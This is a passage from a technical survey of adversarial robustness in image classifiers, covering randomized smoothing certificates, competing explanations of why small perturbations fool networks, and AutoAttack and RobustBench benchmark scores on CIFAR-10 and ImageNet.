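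| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues have the highest figures, but they tested only 100 ImageNet photographs, so their 74% has a standard error of more than four points. Chance could easily explain their lead over Carlini and colleagues at a radius of 0.5, but less easily their lead at 1.5. On CIFAR-10, they certified 54.6% of 500 images at a radius of 0.75 and 46.6% at 1.

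Lei and colleagues' main gain is speed. With 10,000 noisy copies, their smaller model certified an ImageNet photograph in 6 seconds, while the diffusion method of Carlini and colleagues took 3 minutes 52 seconds on the same hardware. They also report higher certified accuracy, but they compared their results with their own re-run of the diffusion method. That re-run used a smaller classifier and certified 61.0% at a radius of 0.5, down from 71.1% in the original.

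Other work combines noise with the deterministic bounds of the last section. In *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) put the noise inside a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 2. They report gains in certified accuracy of up to about 7.3% over earlier defences, with the largest on chest X-rays.

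### More noise, less accuracy

Each row of the table uses the best σ for each radius, so no single classifier achieves the whole row. These are the figures for Carlini and colleagues' method on ImageNet at each noise level.

| σ | No perturbation | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 |

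The underlying classifier gets 88.6% of clean photographs right. Obtaining guarantees at a radius of 2 lowers this to 60%, because the strong noise required destroys detail in every image, attacked or not.

One remedy is to choose σ separately for each image, but an attacker might then change the label by changing σ. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this with a second smoothed classifier that picks σ. The usual procedure certifies one radius within which the choice of σ stays the same and another within which the label stays the same. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two, and the chance that it is wrong is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities. Sun and colleagues also checked their proofs in Lean, a proof assistant.

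Their fine-tuned system certified 60.6% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0, 33.6% at 1.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. It beat the leading earlier method with adjustable noise at all of these radii except 2.0. In their own tests, however, a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8% at the first three radii, and nothing at 2.0. Adjusting σ extended the guarantees to larger radii but lowered the certified percentages by a few points at the radii a fixed σ already covered.

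### The cost of sampling

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image, so the full test set of 10,000 images would take about 42 hours on one graphics processor. Sun and colleagues needed 14 seconds per image for standard smoothing with a diffusion model and 23 seconds for their own method, which used a tenth as many noisy copies. A Lipschitz check is far faster than any of these methods. A certificate also applies to only one input, so a policy that acts step by step would need a further argument to cover a whole rollout.

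Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with a calculation. They approximate most of the network near x by a linear function, calculate how noise would spread through it, and draw samples from the resulting distribution of class probabilities. This was up to 494 times faster on small devices. They describe the certificates as formal guarantees, but the confidence bound covers only the error from sampling the approximate distribution, not the difference between that distribution and the network's real behaviour. The linear approximation assumes small noise, whereas Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image. Without a bound on the approximation error, the certified radii are better treated as estimates.

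### Weak ℓ∞ guarantees in high dimension

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, all d values in an image can change by ε at once, producing a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d. An ℓ2 certificate of radius R therefore guarantees robustness only up to an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √3,072 is about 55.4, so R = 1.16 gives an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.021. This is a little over 5/255, below the usual budget of 8/255.

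An ℓ2 guarantee can be enough at small budgets. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, which requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.435. The best deterministic method in the last section's table certified 66.04%, but Salman and colleagues picked the best of many networks, some trained on extra images. A budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, at which their best networks certified about 25%, well below SortNet's 40.39%.

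In larger images, the same radius R guarantees robustness only to smaller changes in each value. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so R = 1.16 covers changes of up to 0.003 per value, which is less than 1/255. Covering changes of 8/255 would need a radius of about 12.2. Since 100,000 noisy copies limit R to 3.8σ, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

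Changing the type of noise does not help much. Blum, Dick and colleagues proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) that any noise distribution guaranteeing a fixed ℓ∞ radius for every base classifier must have a standard deviation that grows like √d in nearly every pixel. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) and *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) both conclude that Gaussian noise is about as good as any other in how its guarantees scale with d.

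These limits apply to certificates that use only the vote. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) analyses in theory one possible way round them, which is to collect more information about the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images may also tolerate more noise. If an image grows from 56 to 224 pixels a side, averaging each block of 4 × 4 pixels cuts the noise by a factor of four. The image can then tolerate four times the σ, which makes R four times as large. The ℓ∞ guarantee stays the same, because √d also grows by a factor of four. This works only if the network needs no more detail than the smaller image contains. In practice, researchers have mostly used the same values of σ, from 0.25 to 1.0, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

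## 2018 to 2026: competing explanations of why small perturbations work

Researchers still disagree about why ordinary training makes classifiers fragile. The first popular explanation was that small effects add up across thousands of pixels in a nearly linear network. This fits some experiments but conflicts with others. Since 2018, researchers have also proposed the geometry of the data, the size of training sets and the way networks store information as causes.

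### High-dimensional geometry

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task simple enough to analyse exactly. They trained networks to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, in 500 dimensions and with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random points. Yet projected gradient descent along the surface of the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. These errors lay on the sphere itself, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples exist only outside the data distribution.

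On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so nearly all points lie close to any given equator. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong. To keep the errors as far as possible from everything else, one would gather them in a single cap around a pole. (This follows from an isoperimetric inequality, a relative of the fact that a circle has the shortest perimeter for its area.) But in 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the sphere comes within 2.33 standard deviations of the equator, a distance of only 0.10. In general, for a classifier with accuracy p, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

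Φ⁻¹(p)/√n.

Increasing the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 would require cutting the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million. Networks of three different designs all came close to this limit, so on this task they could move their errors much further away only by making far fewer of them.

Photographs and digits are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues found a much looser limit for MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3. Geometry and the error rate together would therefore allow a classifier about five times as robust.

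Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a similar limit for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Take any classifier and any class whose label covers at most half of all possible images. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an error, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

Here U is the highest density of the class, relative to a uniform distribution over all possible images. If U is 1, a perturbation of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of images, however many pixels they have.

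For real images, however, U is enormous, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and most combinations of pixel values look like static. If the images of a class were spread evenly over half the range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, U would be 2³⁰⁷². The formula would then guarantee nothing for perturbations with an ℓ2 length below about 18, far above the usual budget of 0.5.

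Shafahi and colleagues also argued that the number of pixels is not the cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and proved that the perturbation needed to fool any classifier grows in proportion to the image's side length. CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool than networks trained on enlarged digits with almost the same number of input values. Shafahi and colleagues attributed the difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10's photographs.

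Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, used the same kind of geometry to prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its images in an exponentially small part of the space. If every class does, and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, though the proof doesn't provide a way to find it. People recognise objects reliably despite small perturbations, so natural images probably meet these conditions.

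In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues developed a way to estimate from samples how tightly geometry limits robustness on real datasets. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), the estimated limit was far above what the best adversarially trained networks achieved, so this kind of geometry explains only a small part of their vulnerability. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) replaced the heuristic search used in the early estimates with a more accurate method, which strengthened the conclusion.

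### Too few training examples

Even if robust classifiers exist, training may fail to find them because it has too little data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that this can happen even when ordinary accuracy is easy to achieve.

In one example of their setting, each input has 10,000 values. In one class, each value averages either +1 or −1 according to a hidden pattern, and in the other class all the signs are reversed. Every value also contains noise with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can use a single labelled example as its weights. Its margin on a new input is about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,500, so it almost never makes a mistake.

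An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.5 can lower the margin by half the sum of the absolute weights, or about 20,000. The reduction is this large because the weights consist mostly of noise from the one example. Averaging 25 examples cuts the standard deviation of that noise to 1. The attacker can then lower the margin by only about 5,800, and nearly every input is still classified correctly.

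Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method avoids this need for extra examples. When the noise level makes one example just enough for ordinary accuracy in d dimensions, robustness to perturbations of a fixed ℓ∞ size takes roughly √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. But if every value is exactly +1 or −1 before perturbation, one example is enough for robustness too, because a classifier can round each perturbed value back to the nearer of the two. MNIST digits come close to this case, which helps explain the brightness thresholds in Mądry and colleagues' network.

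On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that resisted attacks on almost all its training images but only 47% of test images. A shortage of data would produce this gap, but so would training for too long, as Rice and colleagues later showed. Salvatore and colleagues take the success of adding diffusion-generated images to the training set as further evidence of a data shortage. Schmidt and colleagues' theorem concerns an artificial distribution, so it doesn't establish how many photographs would be enough.

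### Errors under random noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), by Ford and colleagues, linked adversarial examples to a more ordinary failure. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If μ is below one half, the isoperimetric inequality for Gaussian noise guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within

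σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ)

of an error. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23. The noise itself has a length of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image, so a very short extra push is enough to turn a typical noisy copy into an error.

The formula has the same form as the certified radius in randomized smoothing because the extreme case in both is a classifier with a flat boundary. Smoothing uses the formula to prove that the averaged classifier is safe up to some distance, while here it is used to prove that the underlying network is unsafe beyond some distance.

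This helps explain why training on random noise does so little against attacks. To raise the distance from 0.23 to 0.5, a network would have to cut its error rate under the same noise from 1% to about three in ten million. An ordinary test with a few thousand noisy images could not detect most of that improvement.

However, the guarantee applies to noisy images, and the original photograph without the noise could be further from an error. It also doesn't explain why the network makes errors on noisy images at all. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives limits on robustness that apply even to classifiers with no errors on unmodified inputs, so small perturbations can work without ordinary errors.

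### Useful patterns that people don't notice

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues proposed that adversarial perturbations work because they contain real evidence for the wrong class. A photograph may contain faint patterns that help predict its label, and ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps. The paper called these faint patterns non-robust features because a small perturbation can reverse them.

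They tested this by building two training sets. For the first, they altered images so that only the features used by an adversarially trained network remained useful for predicting the label. A new network trained normally on these images was fairly robust, although its training included no adversarial examples.

For the second, they perturbed each image until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as the correct one. An image labelled "cat" might still look like a dog to a person. A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images still classified ordinary test images far more accurately than chance. If the perturbations had been meaningless, the network should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

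The journal *Distill* published several replies in 2019. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled a network, but a new network learned nothing about the real classes from them, so at least some adversarial examples seem to be bugs. Eric Wallace noted that a network can learn much from another network's mistakes even without perturbations, because the mistakes contain information about how the first network classifies. The second training set may therefore work partly by letting one network copy another. The experiments are still good evidence that perturbations can carry useful patterns, but the replies show that a perturbation can fool a network without carrying any.

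### A forced trade-off with accuracy

If fragile patterns are useful, a classifier that stops using them should lose accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues gave an example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) in which this loss is unavoidable. In one version, each input has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the class 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1, that average +0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other.

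Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01 and gives the right class 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from its value for the correct class to its value for the other class. A classifier that relies on the weak features is then wrong 99.87% of the time, while one that relies only on the strong feature is still right 95% of the time.

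No classifier can have the best of both. On clean inputs, the two kinds of feature point to different classes about 5% of the time, and the weak ones are then almost always right. Under attack they conflict 95% of the time, and the strong one is right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of such conflicts, because doing so more often would cause too many clean errors. It therefore gets at most 19% right under attack. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the clean error rate is δ, robust accuracy is at most

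δ · p / (1 − p).

Yang and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020) that standard image datasets differ in an important way from this example, where the attacker can make the weak features of an input from one class statistically indistinguishable from those of the other. They measured the distances between images of different classes, which were typically more than twice the usual perturbation budget. A perturbed image therefore stays closer to its original than to any image of another class, and a rule that labels each input by its nearest image in the dataset would be both accurate and robust on those images.

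Such a rule would do badly on new photographs, so the finding doesn't show that anyone can train a classifier that is both accurate and robust. But it does make it unlikely that the trade-off is inherent in the labels. The loss of accuracy from adversarial training in practice may instead be due to too little data or to the training methods.

### Features that share dimensions

More recent work studies the features inside a network, where a feature is something, such as fur or a wheel, that the network represents as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap usually does little harm because few features are present in any one image.

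An attacker can activate them in unusual combinations. Suppose a network compresses its evidence for four classes, a₁ to a₄, into two numbers,

h₁ = a₁ − a₃ and h₂ = a₂ − a₄,

and uses h₁, h₂, −h₁ and −h₂ as the scores. With evidence of 0.6, 0.5, 0 and 0, the first class wins by 0.6 to 0.5. If an attacker raises a₃ to 0.15, the first score drops to 0.45 and the second class wins, although the evidence for the first class is still the strongest. A network that stored four separate numbers would not make this mistake.

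Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this in small networks of the same kind. Projected gradient descent found perturbations that closely matched those they had calculated from the overlaps (cosine similarity 0.92 to 0.97). When they gave the network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

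Results from the small networks also suggest why attacks transfer. When the features in the training data were independent, different networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network fooled another. Strong correlations between the features made the networks arrange them in nearly the same way, and the transfer rate rose to 98%.

The evidence is weaker for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and tested whether the overlap between classes in that layer predicted how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but clean accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Overlap in that layer therefore explains little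 about attacks on a CIFAR-10 network when the layer has enough dimensions for its classes, though earlier layers may still have more features than dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not necessary.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, they controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often the features appeared. More superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

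In ResNet18, a standard ImageNet network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a few features at a time, and these worked better on adversarially trained networks. They interpret this as less superposition, but other effects of adversarial training might also make layers easier to rebuild. They also found that PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the network's last stage. One-step attacks barely raised the number there, so not every successful attack depends on activating many features.

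A related explanation is that networks use too little of the input. Suppose every value of an input averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other. With 10,000 values, the best classifier uses them all, and an attacker needs an ℓ2 perturbation of about 100 to move an average input to the decision boundary. If a classifier uses only 100 of the values, a perturbation of 10 is enough. Such a classifier can still be very accurate. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that a simple classifier for their spheres could ignore 62% of a 2,000-dimensional input and still have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴.

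*An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) proposed this compression hypothesis, using the example of an MNIST classifier that reduces 784 pixels to ten scores. The University of Iowa (2026) announced a mathematical analysis by several of the same researchers, who concluded that trained networks effectively use a small subset of the meaningful features and can be much less robust than an ideal classifier. They argue that this makes networks fragile even when the training data contains no non-robust features.

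### How many dimensions a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues compared the images that people would call a cat with the inputs that a network confidently classifies as a cat. They call the second set the network's perceptual manifold for that class. For CIFAR-10, it contains every input that the network assigns to the class with a probability above 90%, including inputs that look like static.

To measure its dimension, they collected inputs from the set and calculated the participation ratio,

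(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the variances along the principal directions of the sample. If ten variances are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is 10. For natural images of one class, it was about 10, and a second method based on nearest neighbours gave about 20. For an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072.

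They argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the space, so every image is close to inputs that the network confidently assigns to the wrong class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower dimensions, but even the most robust had a ratio of about 250. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, inputs collected for the classes with the lowest dimensions sometimes looked recognisably like horses or dogs.

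The correlation between measured dimension and fragility is clear, but the sampling method probably accounts for part of it. Each search starts from random noise, follows the gradient towards the chosen class, and stops as soon as the network is more than 90% confident. If a fragile network reaches that confidence after a tiny change, the final input is still almost entirely the original noise. A million samples of the noise alone would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the measured value. In a robust network, the search has to change the noise much more, which gives the samples more shared structure and lowers the ratio. A high measured dimension may be as much a result of fragility as a cause of it.

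Dimension is also different from size. To show how one could cause the other, Salvatore and colleagues modelled each class as a solid ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance from a random point is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. They used radii between 6 and 30, and the distance fell steeply as d rose. But if R is 1, an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions is still 21.6 away from a typical random point, hardly closer than a single point would be, at 22.6. A class must be both high-dimensional and large to come close to everything.

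Their distance measurements partly address this, because the searches travelled less far in networks with high-dimensional classes. Starting from natural images gave similar distances to starting from noise. But a short distance to a wrong class is nearly the definition of fragility, so it can't show what causes fragility. A better test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional classes, without using adversarial examples, and then attack them, but none of the 18 networks was trained this way.

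### Fragile before any training

Most of these explanations depend on what a network learns, but networks with random weights are fragile too. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that adversarial examples exist for untrained convolutional networks with ReLU units and any fixed number of layers. The proof gave no method for finding them, and the perturbations were larger than necessary.

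*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) removed both limitations under somewhat different assumptions. The weights are independent Gaussians, the number of layers is fixed, and the width doesn't increase too much from one layer to the next. The activation function must be smooth, which excludes ReLU but allows smooth versions of it. For any given input with values between −1 and 1, a single gradient step then changes the label assigned by a sufficiently large network with probability at least 95%. The length of the step doesn't grow with the number of input values N, while the length of a typical input grows like √N, so the perturbation becomes a smaller fraction of the input as N grows.

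The proof resembles the old linear explanation. The network has two classes, and the sign of its output decides the label. With high probability, the output is no larger than some constant a, and its slope at the input is at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the slope changes by at most C/3, so it stays above 2C/3. Following it downhill for that distance lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to carry it past zero. (A similar argument covers the single step.)

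This argument doesn't involve training data, so data can't be the only source of fragility. But the theorem doesn't apply to trained networks, whose weights are no longer random and independent. It also doesn't explain why ordinary training fails to make networks robust even though it changes the weights so much, or why adversarial training only partly succeeds.

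## 2020 to 2026: standard tests and what the best classifiers score

Adversarial training makes networks more robust, but by 2020 it was hard to tell which version worked best. Researchers chose and tuned the attacks used to test their own defences, so a high score could come from a robust network or from a weak attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to make scores comparable. It runs four attacks with the same settings for every defence.

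### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Two of the four attacks are forms of projected gradient descent (PGD) that adjust their step size automatically. Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and its loss often stops rising after a few steps. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the full range of allowed perturbations. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41 and 57, and more often after that. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the perturbation with the highest loss so far.

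The first form of Auto-PGD uses the ordinary training loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network's scores are very large, as in defensive distillation. The second maximises

−(z_y − z_r) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, z_r is the highest score of any other class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If a photograph scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.2 for "dog" and 1.1 for the next class, the loss is −0.9/3.0, or −0.3. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at −0.3, so large scores no longer hide the gradient. AutoAttack uses a slightly different version that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

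The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the decision boundary as locally flat and moves towards it. The fourth, Square Attack, is the random search that needs only the network's scores. It makes up to 5,000 tries per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows why one attack is not enough. It gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, under perturbations of 8/255 or very slightly less, for PGD training and three other defences: neural level sets (2019), Jacobian regularisation (2020) and k-Winners-Take-All (2020).

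| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

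The three gradient attacks agree to within half a point on the network trained with PGD. On each of the other networks, at least one attack misses most of the errors. The second network's scores were so large that the usual loss had zero gradient for almost every pixel value. FAB did not fool the k-Winners-Take-All network on any image, and the attack that doesn't use gradients did best against it.

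Of the 48 networks whose reported accuracy AutoAttack lowered, 13 lost more than 10 points and eight lost more than 30. The designers of the one network whose accuracy it did not lower had used 200-step PGD from 180 random starts, and AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of their figure with much less computation. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of one network from 2019 from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, far below what plain PGD training achieves.

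The scores are still upper estimates of robust accuracy, but they can be very close to the true value. For a CIFAR-10 network trained to be verifiable, RobustBench lists 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% proven robust accuracy. Such networks are probably easier than most to attack well, so the gap may be larger for other networks.

### RobustBench and the defences it excludes

Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack to rank networks on RobustBench. Designers have to publish a paper and share the trained network, and the organisers rerun the test. The perturbation limit for ImageNet is 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR.

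The rules exclude networks whose gradient with respect to the input is zero (for example, because they round the pixel values first), classifiers that use randomness, and classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image, as Defense-GAN did when it searched for the generated digit closest to the input. Standard attacks often fail on these defences even when the defences add little robustness.

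A drawback of these exclusions is that the ranking omits randomized smoothing, which is random but comes with proofs. The argument for excluding random defences is that they keep producing inflated scores. A recent example is purification, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model before classifying. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, describes 2025 work by Kassis and others in which purification's robustness collapsed once they calculated the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness.

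RobustBench also accepts results from other attacks and lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. AutoAttack warns of possible masked gradients if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. The organisers added this warning because of k-Winners-Take-All. When they ran Square Attack on it 30 times instead of once, its accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

### Scores on CIFAR-10

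The network that ranks first on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The table gives scores, in per cent, for some of the steps that led to it. TRADES is a refinement of PGD training. Carmon and others added unlabelled photographs to the training data in 2019, and Wang and others used a better image generator in 2023.

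| Training | Extra images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues | none | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| TRADES (tested at 7.9/255) | none | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Carmon and others | unlabelled photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| Wang and others | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points after Mądry and colleagues' result, while the basic method stayed the same. Better training rules account for some of the early gain, but less than the TRADES row suggests, because Rice and colleagues reached 53.42% using PGD training with early stopping, though their network was twice as wide as the TRADES one.

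Extra training data helped more. In a 2020 DeepMind paper, adding extra images raised the robust accuracy of one network design from 57.14% to 65.87% and its clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' argument that robustness requires more training examples than ordinary accuracy.

Synthetic images can replace most of the extra photographs. An image generator trained on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training photographs can produce as many new ones as anyone wants, and RobustBench does not count them as extra data. Their quality matters as well as their number. With networks of the same design, Wang and others reached 70.69% with 50 million images, while an earlier group using an older generator reached 66.10% with 100 million. (The two groups also trained somewhat differently, so image quality may not explain the whole gap.)

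That earlier group also got higher scores from larger networks. The three it trained on its 100 million images scored 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%, from smallest to largest.

Progress on the leaderboard has since stopped. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust networks in this ranking in July 2026, the newest from 2024. Better networks may exist that nobody has submitted. Researchers still use the test, though. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports AutoAttack results at 8/255 and describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark.

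### A scaling law and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from generators of different quality, and fitted a formula for the loss:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. B and E depend on image quality, so the formula can predict the effect of a perfect image generator.

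The computation needed for training is proportional to N × D. As computation increases, the formula gives the lowest loss when N and D grow at nearly the same rate, so ten times the computation should be used for about three times the parameters and three times the images. By this rule, Wang and others had used too large a network and too few images. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third the size and reached 71.59%, about a point higher. Their record network took more computation. Another network, trained on synthetic images alone, reached 71.7%.

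The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect images. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available in 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the record network, so the 90% figure extrapolates far beyond the data. Scaling up current methods will not bring robust accuracy close to 90% with any realistic amount of computation, but a better training method could change the constants in the formula.

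To find out what causes the ceiling on accuracy, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 perturbed test images that their best network had misclassified. They got about 64% right on average. If people got the other 7,371 right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, would score 85.31% on the same assumption.

Even a budget of 8/255 is evidently enough to change the correct label of some of these tiny images. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers (the three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid, or about 7% of the whole test set. Some showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example because a horse now looked like another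 animal.

Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. A gap of 17 points remains, so the invalid images explain only part of the network's errors.

The close match between the predicted ceiling and the human score is weaker evidence than it looks. The human score comes from three researchers who know the dataset, a small and unusual sample. The attack was designed to fool the network, so the score does not measure human robustness. The score also depends on which network the attack targets, because perturbations made for robust networks fool people more often than those made for ordinary ones.

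### Other datasets and the cost in clean accuracy

Harder datasets have lower scores. On RobustBench, the best network for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy. For ImageNet, Bunzel lists a top network with 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under AutoAttack. The ImageNet robust accuracy is higher partly because perturbations are limited to 4/255, and an attack adapted to that network might lower it.

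Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary network would achieve. Bunzel looked up that figure for 186 robust networks. The table shows how many percentage points lower their clean accuracy is on average.

| Test | Networks | Below a standard network of similar design | Below the best standard network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 7.71 |
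| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 17.88 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 29.47 |

Neither comparison isolates the accuracy lost by making a network robust. The last column probably overstates the loss, because the best standard networks often have newer designs and may have trained on enormous outside collections. The other column may understate it for recent networks, because its baselines are published figures for standard networks, which generally did not have millions of synthetic images to train on. For about half of the robust networks, Bunzel had no figure for the exact design and used the figure for a related design.

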